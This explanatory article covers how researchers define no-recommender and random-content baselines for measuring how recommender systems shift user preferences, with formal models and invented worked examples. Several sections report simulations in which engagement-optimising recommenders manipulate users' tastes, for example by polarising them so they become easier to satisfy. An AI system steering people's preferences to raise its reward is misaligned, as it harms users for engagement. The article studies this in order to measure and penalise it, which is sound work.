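# No-recommender and random-content baselines for measuring how recommender systems change preferences

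## What it means to say that a recommender changed someone's preferences

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, usually from data on past behaviour. Recommenders arrange the posts on Facebook and X, the videos on YouTube and TikTok, the films on Netflix and the profiles on Tinder. Researchers have long asked whether these systems also change what their users like, for example whether someone who uses a video app for two years ends up with different tastes because of its recommender. To answer this, one has to compare the person's preferences today with the preferences they would have had if events had gone differently. That alternative course of events is called the baseline. The two simplest baselines are a world with no recommender and a world in which items appear at random.

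### From history to slate and back again

Recommenders work in much the same way across platforms. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) says that Facebook's software gathers some of the available public content and looks up signals about the user's past behaviour, such as the posts they shared in the last 180 days. It uses these to predict, among other things, how long the user will look at each post, and ranks the posts accordingly. Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the process for social media in general in somewhat more detail. Software removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules, cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 candidates, scores each candidate mostly by the engagement it will probably attract, and then reorders the results, for instance to keep one creator from filling the list. In a simplified scoring formula Brown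 reproduces, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and probable clickbait loses points.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the interaction between a person and a recommender as a loop. At each step t, the recommender shows the person a slate sₜ, which is a set of items from the catalogue of everything it could show, and the person picks one item, xₜ. The policy π is the rule that turns the person's history (all the slates and choices so far) into the next slate. The person's preferences uₜ are a list of numbers, one for each item feature. The value of an item x to that person is the dot product uₜ · x, which is large when the item is rich in features the person likes. After each choice, the person's internal state, which includes their preferences, moves to a new value that depends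 on the old state and the slate, and the loop repeats.

A recommender can change someone's preferences in that last step, the update. The slate at one step affects what the person likes at the next, and the choice that follows is added to the history that the policy uses to build another slate.

### Why a change of taste can raise the score

If engineers train a recommender only to win the next click, nothing in its training rewards it for what the person will like next month. Many objectives now reach further than that. YouTube moved from click-through rate to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective as the expected value of a sum, Σ γᵗRₜ. Here Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back and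 stays active within a set window after step t, and 0 if not, while γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later returns less weight. (Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the deployed system relies on earlier signs, such as saving a picture.)

Under a sum of this kind, a slate that loses clicks today can still raise the total if it makes the person easier to please tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues say some tastes are easier to satisfy because the catalogue may hold more for them, or because strong tastes tend to produce more engagement than weak ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that a recommender can also more easily serve people whose behaviour it can predict. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an example with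 three bands. Fans of Band C listen far more than fans of Band A, so a recommender that optimises total listening may start offering Band C to someone who has only ever played Band A.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small simulation of the effect. A recommender shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on right-wing ones with probability 0.1, and the simulation caps every probability at 0.75. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan. Thirty left-wing articles in a row would bring 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles (an invented number) were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles to the cap, those ten would bring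 one click on average and the next twenty, all left-wing, would bring 15, for a total of 16. The trained recommender found strategies of this sort for four of its five users, all but the centrist.

Carroll and colleagues got a similar result in their own simulation. A long-horizon policy averaged 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for a short-horizon policy that looked only one choice ahead. But the items users chose were worth −0.08 under the long-horizon policy and 1.99 under the short-horizon one when valued by the users' initial preferences. The short-horizon policy also shifted preferences, though by less, so a recommender can shift preferences without being rewarded for it.

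Neither simulation is evidence about how often this happens on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender. Carroll's group said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders exert this kind of manipulative influence in practice.

### Nobody observes a preference

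Researchers can read a simulated user's preferences directly from the program, but they must infer a real person's preferences from clicks, viewing times, ratings and survey answers. This inference relies on a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences and the slate of items shown together produce behaviour.

Brown shows how much depends on such an assumption. Someone scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it and want more like it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it and watched anyway, or looked up from the screen because their spouse was talking. The log is the same in every case. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same point with two students who have each clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their responses to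 an article on federal politics would probably differ, but until then their records match.

Carroll and colleagues assume a standard choice model, the conditional logit. The chance that a person picks item x is proportional to p(x) · exp(β u · x), where p(x) is how common the item is on the slate and β measures how consistently the person picks what they like best. Suppose there are only two kinds of video, politics and everything else, and over two years the share of a viewer's time spent on politics rises from 20% to 50%. If the viewer likes both kinds equally and the share of politics on the slates rises from 20% to 50%, viewing rises by the same amount with no change of taste. If instead the slates stay at 20% politics, and the exponential term for politics grows from equal to the term for other videos to four times as large, viewing also ends at 50% (0.2 × 4 against 0.8 × 1), but the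 viewer's taste has changed a great deal. An analyst can tell these histories apart with a record of the slates, but not from viewing times alone.

Even with a complete record of slates, an analyst can't infer a user's preferences with certainty. In the logit model, doubling the strength of preferences has the same effect on predicted clicks as halving the noise in choices, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that more than one belief about a person's preferences may fit the same choices. Their estimates held up fairly well in simulations where they deliberately used a wrong choice model. The error tended to make predictions of users' choices worse, so checking those predictions may reveal it.

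A field experiment suggests that the worry about slates matters in practice. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign aimed at a platform's users produced lasting changes in their engagement. The evidence points to the recommender, which had learned from users' behavior during the campaign and changed what their feeds showed, rather than to persuasion alone. A simpler source of error is that a different person may start using an account, as *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) notes in discussing a well-known set of film ratings.

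Asking people directly avoids some of this, but their answers may not match their clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. So a person's clicks could shift towards angry political content over two years while their survey answers stayed the same. Whether that counts as a change in preferences depends on which measure is treated as the preference. Strictly speaking, a study that has only click data has found a change in behaviour.

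### Compared with what?

Even if the 20% and 50% figures accurately measure the viewer's preference, it is still unclear how much of the rise the recommender caused.

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes, which Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, explain in a short introduction. A potential outcome is the value that some quantity would take for a given person under a given treatment. Each person has one potential outcome per treatment, and the effect of one treatment relative to another is the difference between the two. Write Y(π) for the viewer's preference after two years under the policy actually in use, and Y(b) for the same viewer's preference on the same date under a baseline b. The induced preference shift is then

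Y(π) − Y(b).

Only Y(π) happens, because a viewer can't live through the same two years twice, so the second term is always an estimate or an assumption. Randomized experiments can estimate the average shift across many people, but they generally leave each person's shift unknown. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, add the condition that the treatment must be well defined. Their example of a failure is the effect of obesity on heart disease. People can become thinner through diet, surgery or illness, with different consequences for the heart, so "the effect of not being obese" has no single value. A baseline must be well defined too.

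The easiest baseline to obtain is the initial-preference baseline, which is the preferences people had at the start of the measurement, held fixed. A before-and-after comparison subtracts the viewer's starting preference, 20%, from their preference at the end. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) use this baseline in simulation in *Understanding or Manipulation*. Each simulated user scores every item in the catalogue, one at a time, before any recommendations, and the researchers measure later shifts from those scores. They found that algorithms that got more clicks tended to get a smaller proportion of them on items the users had originally favoured. The method is reasonable for simulated people because they don't age or follow the news unless they are programmed to.

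People's preferences can change without a recommender. A before-and-after comparison therefore gives the recommender's effect only if, without the recommender, the second measurement would have equalled the first. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, a study of doctoral students that used the same design, states this assumption. It may be tolerable for a short course, but over two years a viewer gets older, an election takes place, friends take up a cause, and political programmes go in or out of fashion. The comparison attributes the effects of all these changes to the recommender. Methodologists call outside events "history" and people's own development "maturation". *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians* observes that maturation can matter more as the gap between measurements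 grows.

A before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect. If the viewer's interest in politics would have faded to 10% without the recommender, but the recommender kept it at 20%, the comparison would show no change.

Carroll and colleagues use initial preferences as one of their yardsticks, but call the idea very crude. They also see a danger in optimising for it, since the recommender that scored best would keep people's tastes from changing. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention a user who becomes interested in politics unprompted. A system that kept relying on an old model of that person's tastes would serve them badly.

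We can also assume two outcomes for the invented viewer that nobody could observe for a real one. After two years, the share of time on politics would have reached 35% with no recommender and 45% with random content.

| Baseline | Share of time on politics under the baseline | Share under the actual recommender | Induced preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
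| No recommender | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| Random content | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The same viewer has a shift of 30, 15 or 5 points over the same two years, depending on what the comparison is. Better measurement would not make the three figures agree, because each is a measure of something different. The claim that the recommender raised this person's interest in politics by 15 points is incomplete without the words "compared with having no recommender".

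The no-system baseline is the preferences people would have had without a recommender. Some formal models represent this condition with an inaction policy, which always takes a "do nothing" action. The random-policy baseline is the preferences people would have had if a recommender had picked their items at random. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender to approximate having no recommender.

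## Preferences with no recommender: one phrase for several different worlds

A study that uses the no-system baseline has to work out what the viewer would have liked after two years with no recommender. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this baseline formally by giving the system in its model a "do nothing" action. The definition is exact whenever such an action exists, but a feed must show something in some order, so "no recommender" could mean at least six different things.

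### A policy that does nothing

The 2024 model describes a person by a reward function, which scores every action the system could take. Everything about the person that affects those scores at step t is written θₜ. It corresponds to the preferences uₜ in the 2022 model, but also includes beliefs and emotions. Over time the person goes through a sequence ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). This sequence may depend partly on chance, so each policy π gives a probability distribution over sequences, P(ξ | π).

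Carroll and colleagues then assume that one of the available actions is a no-operation. The inaction policy, πₙₒₒₚ, takes that action at every step. Two definitions build on it:

- The *natural reward evolution* is P(ξ | πₙₒₒₚ). This is how likely each possible course of the person's wants would be if the system never did anything.
- A policy π *influences* the reward function if P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | πₙₒₒₚ). In words, the system influences someone if it makes any course of their wants more or less likely than it would have been under inaction.

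The first example in their formal model has a user called Bob. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which leaves him with his natural outlook or returns him to it. Under the inaction policy, Bob keeps his natural outlook throughout. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist from the second step on. The two policies produce different distributions, so always showing him conspiracy theories counts as influence.

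The induced preference shift, Y(π) − Y(b), compares preferences on a single date. The 2024 definition compares whole histories and counts any difference between them as influence. Suppose a viewer's interest in politics would have stayed constant under inaction, and a policy is equally likely to raise it or lower it by 10 points. The average shift is zero, but the policy still influences the viewer. The influence doesn't have to be intended, either. Carroll and colleagues add that even a policy trained only to be as random as possible would count if it happened to move people's preferences off their natural course.

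All of this depends on πₙₒₒₚ, which the paper assumes rather than constructs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is challenging to define in practice. They still find the idea helpful for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define. An appendix lists the baselines that researchers have used for social media. A reverse-chronological feed may be the most common, and others are a different recommender, no platform at all, and random recommendations.

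This difficulty arises in one of the paper's own examples, where a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Neither option amounts to doing nothing, so the paper treats showing news as the no-operation because a site that ranks by upvotes, such as Reddit, would probably serve news by default. It admits that this is "somewhat arbitrary", but the choice affects which recommenders count as influencing users. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that always showed clickbait would by definition have no influence on anyone, and one that switched to news would have some.

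Elsewhere in the same paper, inaction means that the system is absent or doesn't exist. The single symbol πₙₒₒₚ therefore already covers two different situations, one in which a person's site shows news by default and one in which the person has no site.

### Six ways to have no recommender

Suppose the viewer's app drops its recommender tomorrow. Predicting the viewer's tastes in two years would require knowing what fills the time once spent on recommended videos, who then chooses what the viewer watches, and whether creators keep making the same things. All three depend on what replaces the recommender.

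Researchers often use a chronological feed as the no-recommender condition, as in an experiment that Northwestern University (2026) reported. The viewer keeps the app, so the change may free up only a little time. What the viewer sees depends on whom they follow and how often those accounts post. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court?* observes that such a feed is not neutral, because it rewards frequent posters. Designing one also takes many decisions, such as whether a Facebook feed should include posts from groups the user has joined or posts on which friends have commented. On YouTube or Spotify, a feed of every new item in order of arrival would be practically useless. Creators wouldn't notice if one viewer switched to a chronological feed, but if everybody did, people who now make one careful video a month would have a reason to post something every day.

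If an editor chose the front page, every visitor would see the same one. Editors can look at only a small fraction of what people upload, so most small creators would lose their audience, and the rest would learn what editors like. A viewer with unusual interests would probably get bored and spend more time elsewhere.

With search only, the app opens on an empty search box. Viewers can choose only among things they already know to ask for, and software still has to rank the results. This would free up much more of their time, since nothing plays until they type something. Creators would write their titles around common queries. A video on a subject nobody had heard of would have few ways to reach anyone.

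European law requires another kind of feed, one without profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, obliges very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one such option for each of their recommender systems. The threshold is 45 million monthly users, according to the law firm Freshfields. The article rules out only profiling, so newest first, most watched first, an editor's selection and random order could all qualify, and they would have different effects on the viewer's time and on creators. If the platform puts the most watched videos first, the viewer sees what other people's recommenders have made popular, because many of those people still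 have their recommenders on.

It is also unclear how many people use this option for long. GFF (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, alleged in a complaint that Facebook and Instagram make it hard to find and prevent users from setting it as the default. EDRi (2026), which campaigns for digital rights, published a similar complaint about YouTube. If they are right, records of people "without profiling" cover an unusually determined group, some of whom keep ending up back in the profiled feed. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025), says platforms should present the options equally and limit their data collection while the option without profiling is on.

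American legislators have instead proposed a list of permitted ways to sort a feed. Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, cites a bill under which platforms would keep their immunity from liability if they sorted items chronologically, by average user rating, or in one of the other listed orders. These orders would produce very different feeds, a problem Stray discusses under the heading "No neutral baseline". Research on algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that a recommender gives some content, has the same problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines amplification relative to "some other neutral baseline". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, object that amplification is not well defined, and that comparison with a baseline algorithm is only one of three common readings of the term.

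The viewer could also delete the app while everyone else keeps it. All the time they spent on it may then go to television, playing in a band, or a rival app with its own recommender, in which case "no recommender" means a different recommender. If they switch to television or a rival app, whoever programmes the channel or runs the app now chooses the content. Creators carry on as before, and the viewer's friends still talk to the viewer about subjects the original app promotes.

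Finally, "no recommender" could mean a society in which no platform recommends anything to anyone. People would find things to watch through friends, search, broadcasters and subscriptions, as many did before feeds. Creators would certainly make different things, as would the newspapers, political parties and advertisers that have learned to work with feeds. The viewer's friends would have different interests too.

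### What counts as the same treatment

Epidemiologists are familiar with this problem because many medical treatments come in several forms. They call the relevant requirement consistency. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, write it as Yᵃ = Y for everyone who received treatment a. This means that if a person gets a, the outcome we observe must be the outcome they would have under a. The requirement assumes that a refers to one specific treatment, so it can fail even though it looks obvious.

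The earlier example, "not being obese", does not specify a single intervention, because people can become thinner in ways that affect the heart differently. Hernán and Robins also say that a study of exercise should specify how people would otherwise spend the time, such as rehearsing with a band or watching television. Similarly, a study of people who give up an app has to specify how they spend the time they would have spent on it.

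Some details can safely be left unspecified, such as whether joggers circle the park clockwise. Hernán and Robins ask only that no *meaningful* vagueness remain, and they leave it to experts to judge whether any does.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k. If a is surgery, k might be the surgeon. One can ignore k when each person would have the same outcome under every version, a condition known as treatment-variation irrelevance. This condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, a viewer's shoe size will be the same in every world without a recommender, but their interest in politics may differ between them.

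Let Y(0, k) be the viewer's preference after two years in version k of "no recommender". A person without the app has no viewing time on it, so suppose we measure preference in every world by giving the viewer the same set of videos at the end and recording the share of time they spend on politics. The actual recommender again leads to 50%, and all the figures are invented.

| Version of "no recommender" | Share of time on politics | Induced preference shift |
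|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 45% | 5 points |
| Editor's front page | 30% | 20 points |
| Search only | 25% | 25 points |
| Feed without profiling, most watched first | 40% | 10 points |
| Off the platform, evenings with a band | 20% | 30 points |
| Off the platform, evenings with television news | 55% | −5 points |
| Society with no recommenders | 35% | 15 points |

The 35% used earlier for "no recommender" fits only the last row. In the television news row, the effect has the opposite sign, because the recommender has made the viewer less interested in politics than they would have been with television news.

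One option is to average over the versions. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon may care most about the average result across surgeons. Likewise, a government considering a ban on recommenders might want the average over whatever people would do instead, but it would need to know how likely each alternative is. If the viewer is equally likely to join a band or watch television news, the expected share is 37.5% and the shift is 12.5 points. If the band is four times as likely, the share is 27% and the shift is 23 points.

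For the same reason, two sound experiments can disagree. Hernán and Robins describe two imaginary surgical trials with the same protocol and identical populations. Almost nobody dies in the first, where high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons, but many die in the second, where patients go to surgeons regardless of risk. Similarly, two platforms could each switch off recommendations for a random group of users, replace them with different things, and measure different shifts in preferences.

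Writing a person's outcome as a function of that person's own treatment also assumes, as VanderWeele and Hernan explain, that other people's treatments don't affect the outcome. With social media they very likely do, through friends and through what creators make. The viewer's preference without the app is therefore undefined until we specify whether everyone else still has the app.

### Searching without help

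In *To Recommend or Not?*, Chang and Ugander (2021) try to describe a world without recommenders precisely. They compare two ways a person might end up with a film to watch. In their model, each user and film has a position in a space of attributes, and a user enjoys a film more the closer it is to their own position.

In the "organic" model, users search by themselves. They know their own tastes exactly but judge films from trailers or reviews, which give a noisy reading of each film's position. They then choose the film that seems closest to their tastes. In the recommender model, the software has every film's exact position but only a noisy reading of the user's, for example from one film the user recently enjoyed. It picks the film closest to that estimate, and the user watches it. Chang and Ugander deliberately kept everything else the same, including the catalogue, the form of the noise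 and the rule for choosing.

The results differ all the same. Suppose that positions lie on a line and follow a bell curve around zero. If films have variance V, the noise has variance N and the catalogue is very large, an unaided user at position x ends up on average with a film at

x · V / (V + N).

With V = 1 and N = 0.5, a user at 0.75 who chooses without the recommender gets films at 0.5 on average. More films lie near the middle than at the edges, so a film that looks like 0.75 is more often a middling film with a misleading trailer than an extreme one. The recommender's picks average 0.75 because its errors about the user fall equally in both directions.

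The recommender still does worse for this user. Its picks match the user's position on average but vary more, and the expected squared distance from the user to the film is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for unaided search. At these settings, the recommender does better only for users more than about 1.22 from the centre.

Chang and Ugander also let the users or the software correct for noise by moving each estimate part of the way towards the average. This correction, called shrinkage, reverses the comparison. The values in the table come from their formulas, with a variance of 1 for both users and films and 0.5 for the noise.

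| Who finds the film | How they treat noisy evidence | Average film for a user at 0.75 | Variance of the films all users end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, unaided | At face value | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Recommender | At face value | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| User, unaided | With shrinkage | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Recommender | With shrinkage | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The recommender nearly doubles the variance of what people watch if both take the evidence at face value, but halves it if both use shrinkage. So even with a fixed catalogue and unaided search as the baseline, whether recommenders make people's viewing more alike depends on how carefully the searchers treat the evidence.

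The pattern also held in a more realistic simulation. Chang and Ugander estimated positions in five dimensions from about a million MovieLens film ratings, then simulated 300 users and 2,514 films. Unaided search again favoured users with central tastes. More shrinkage again increased the variety of chosen films under unaided search and reduced it under the recommender. They conclude that recommenders fundamentally alter how people interact with content.

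Chang and Ugander have shown this for their model, but the model contains no preference change. Each user chooses once from a fixed position, so the model gives a difference in what people watch but no value for Y(0, k). Chang and Ugander suggest that a user who keeps getting films away from their own position might eventually move, but they leave repeated choices, learning and randomized trials of unaided search to later work. The search is also unrealistically thorough, because the simulated user considers evidence on all 2,514 films before choosing one, and the model ignores the effort this would take. Finally, Chang and Ugander ask how the world would differ without recommenders, but their model keeps the same catalogue. They note that what people choose may guide what creators make next.

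### Naming one version

Still, Chang and Ugander's model suggests that one can make "no recommender" precise enough to serve as a baseline by picking one version and describing it. VanderWeele and Hernán's general method is to treat each version as a separate treatment. The version doesn't have to be feasible. Hernán and Robins recall that scientists considered the effects of genetic variants on disease well enough defined before anyone could modify genes. By that standard, a society without recommenders is a legitimate baseline if someone can describe it in enough detail.

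The reply works, but it changes the question. Hernán and Robins argue that once researchers have specified by what means and between what ages people become obese, they are studying the effect of those means and no longer "the effect of obesity". Similarly, an experiment with a chronological feed can show that the recommender raised the viewer's interest in politics by 5 points compared with that feed. That result answers a narrower question than what recommenders have done to politics.

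Defining a no-recommender world precisely is also of little use without data on people who have lived in it. Suppose a study defines a heart transplant as one performed by a surgeon who has done at least ten in the past five years, but every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine. The treatment is clear, but nobody in the data received it. A platform can put thousands of users on a chronological feed next week, but no current records cover a society that grew up with social media and no recommenders. Researchers will therefore learn most about the versions closest to the present system, in which creators, friends and rival apps stay as they are. Splitting one treatment into several also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes every estimate less certain.

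Some epidemiologists think the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016), Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce object that it would stop researchers from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes and would confine them to studying interventions. In a follow-up, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined, and find the notion of an intervention entirely unclear. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* reports much debate among philosophers, too, over which interventions qualify.

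People can sensibly worry about recommenders without having a particular replacement in mind, so the objection has some force. But they can still be specific by stating a claim that holds across a list of versions. For the invented viewer, the recommender raised interest in politics by 5 to 30 points compared with every version in the table except evenings of television news. Anyone who thinks the viewer might well have watched the news instead can't yet say whether the recommender raised or lowered that interest.

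## Preferences under random content: how the baseline is defined and computed

The random-policy baseline fills each slate with items drawn at random from the catalogue, regardless of the person's history. This simple rule makes it seem easier to define than a world without recommenders. Carroll and colleagues proposed the baseline in 2022 as a stand-in for how tastes would change "naturally", and worked out how to estimate preferences under it from a platform's ordinary records.

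### From an all-knowing viewer to a random slate

Nobody has a full account of which preference changes are harmful, so Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company about to launch a new recommender list a few ways preferences could develop that seem safe, and flag any recommender that leads people far from them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short forerunner, already included this idea under the name "safe policy". A flag only means that somebody should investigate, because the list will be incomplete and some flagged recommenders will be harmless.

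Keeping the initial preferences is one candidate for a safe course, but people's tastes change anyway. The other candidate is natural change, and the argument from there to random content goes like this:

1. People's preferences change naturally, and we can more or less trust natural change.
2. Natural change is what would happen to an "omniscient" person, who could reach everything in the catalogue, had the ability to take it all in, and had full agency over how their own preferences developed.
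3. No such person exists, so there will never be data on one.
4. A random recommender at least removes the recommender's agency. It isn't steering anyone, so it can't steer people into a false idea of what content is available.
5. Preferences under a random recommender are therefore an approximation to natural change, and large departures from them deserve a closer look.

Step 2 replaces ordinary life with an ideal in which the viewer knows the whole catalogue. People who have never had a recommender know the films their friends mention and whatever is on television. Someone who had taken in everything available might come to love Mongolian throat singing, which they would never have found by themselves. The word "natural" therefore covers two different baselines: what people would have come to like anyway, and what they would come to like if they were fully informed. Carroll and colleagues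 (2024) discuss related ideals from philosophy, such as judging actions by the reactions of an ideal observer, and point out that no real person can reach the states of mind these ideals describe. The omniscient viewer seems to be another such ideal.

Step 4 loses more. A viewer who gets fifty random slates of ten videos each day would need more than five years to be shown a million videos. Taking agency away from the recommender also doesn't give any to the viewer. If a video about woodworking made a person with full agency want to see more, they would go and find some. The random recommender shows woodworking no more often than before, so the viewer's interest may well fade. A search box is closer to the ideal in this respect, because the viewer can use it to look for more woodworking videos.

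On average, random slates give people a fair impression of the catalogue. If a recommender shows little but angry politics, people may conclude that there is little else to watch and adapt to that. The omniscient person would know what else there is, and someone on random slates would have at least a rough idea. Carroll and colleagues also use random slates to approximate having no recommender, which is harder to justify because hardly anybody without a recommender watches things at random.

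### Predicting preferences that nobody recorded

Few platforms have shown people random slates for long enough to measure the preferences they end up with. Carroll and colleagues therefore predict those preferences from records of what people saw and chose under other recommendation policies.

They train a transformer, a type of neural network that works well on sequences, to predict a person's next choice from their past slates and choices. An ordinary click predictor would go straight from the history to a probability for each item. This network has to go through preferences. It outputs a probability distribution over what the person's preferences might be, and the assumed choice model turns that distribution and the next slate into predicted choices:

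P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history).

The first factor on the right is the choice model, which the researchers fix in advance, and the network learns the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error between the predicted choices and the real ones. The network learns whatever preferences best reproduce the real choices when fed through the choice model, because the training data doesn't include the preferences themselves.

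To see what a different policy would do, the researchers then let the network stand in for the person:

1. The network estimates the person's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had really happened, and goes back to the start.

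Many such runs, averaged, give the expected preferences at each later date. If the new policy is the random recommender, the result is an estimate of natural change from now on. (Estimating what would have happened from a person's first day on the platform also requires a reconstruction of their starting preferences.)

The method has to assume a choice model, because learning from choices alone both how preferences change and how they lead to choices would probably be too hard. The standard algorithm for learning both at once assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and Carroll and colleagues expect neither to be true of people. They add that earlier work on preference shifts assumed the entire process of preference change, so assuming only the choice model is an improvement.

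It is difficult to predict how people will respond to a policy they haven't experienced, even when the prediction isn't about preferences. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2026) tested eight simulators of online shoppers against a real experiment in which a large Asian shopping platform compared two ranking policies. Each simulator predicted how much the change of policy would affect the click-through rate. The predicted effects ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real one. Six of the eight were too small, and the closest was 0.713 times the real effect. Zhao and colleagues could check these predictions against the platform's click data, but there is no such data for preferences under random slates. A random feed also probably differs from a platform's usual ranking more than two of its own rankings differ from each other.

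### The measure D

Carroll and colleagues score a policy π against a baseline b with

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(π) − xₜ · uₜ(b) ].

Here xₜ is the item the person picks at step t under π, uₜ(π) represents their preferences at that step, and uₜ(b) represents the preferences they would have had at that step under the baseline. E is an average over whatever is uncertain. The first product is the item's value to the person given their preferences under π, and the second is its value given their baseline preferences. D is large when people enjoy items that they would not have enjoyed under the baseline.

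So D measures a preference shift only through its effect on the value of the chosen items. In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Some invented cases show how D behaves for a single choice.

| Actual taste | Baseline taste | Chosen item | Contribution to D |
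|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 80° | 270° | 1 − (−0.985) = 1.985 |
| 270° | 80° | 175° | −0.087 − (−0.087) = 0 |
| 120° | 80° | 90° | 0.866 − 0.985 = −0.119 |

In the second row, the tastes are almost opposite, but D is zero because the item suits both equally badly. In the third row, D is negative because the person picked something that their baseline self would have liked even more. D is not a true distance, because it can be negative, can be zero when the tastes differ, and changes when π and b are swapped, since it then uses the items chosen under b. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D.

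Zero isn't a neutral score, either, because D can be large even when the policy and the baseline are identical. Suppose we compare the random recommender with itself, and people on random slates end up at 80° or 270° with equal probability and always pick items that match their taste exactly. The items are worth 1 to the people who pick them. But the baseline is a second, independent random run, so the baseline self has the same taste only half the time, and the items are worth (1 − 0.985)/2, or about 0.008, to it on average. D is then about 0.99 per choice.

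### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with each direction on the circle standing for a kind of content. In a talk on the paper, they gave sensationalised news and dry journalism as examples of what the directions might represent. The catalogue contains equal amounts of every kind of content, and users' initial tastes are centred around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

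Two places on the circle attract users. The choice model's consistency parameter, β, has a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Under the logit formula, a user choosing from an even mix of all content gets items worth about 0.45 on average when β is 1 and about 0.86 when it is 4. A user whose taste has moved to 270° is therefore more predictable and gets much more value from the same slate. The researchers designed the model this way so that recommenders could gain by shifting users' tastes.

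The users also partly choose their own preferences, leaning towards ones they expect to be easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this from a model by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. In this choice, existing preferences get a weight of 0.9 and possible new ones get 0.1. Users base their expectations on the latest slate and exaggerate whatever was common on it. The share they expect of each kind of content is proportional to the cube of its share on that slate. After a slate that is 60% one kind and 40% another, a user expects about 77% of the next slate to be the first kind. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by filling slates with one kind of content.

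The network was trained and tested on 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each. In half of them, a recommender showed slates concentrated around directions it picked at random. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time, so about 40% of all slates were exactly what the random recommender would have shown. The network's predictions of how 1,000 users' tastes would develop under the random recommender closely matched how they actually developed, but its training data included many of that recommender's slates. The researchers say they chose the data to imitate a platform whose past policies were similar to the random one. A network trained on data from a platform that has always ranked by engagement would have to extrapolate much further.

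### What the recommenders did to the users

The researchers trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. The long-horizon policy discounted future engagement only slightly (γ = 0.99), and the short-horizon policy ignored it (γ = 0). They also trained a penalised version of each, whose reward was engagement minus both a multiple of D from initial preferences and a multiple of D from the random baseline. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences, and the two values of D found by subtracting these totals. The researchers calculated the totals with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes change.

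| Policy | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-baseline preferences | D from initial | D from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
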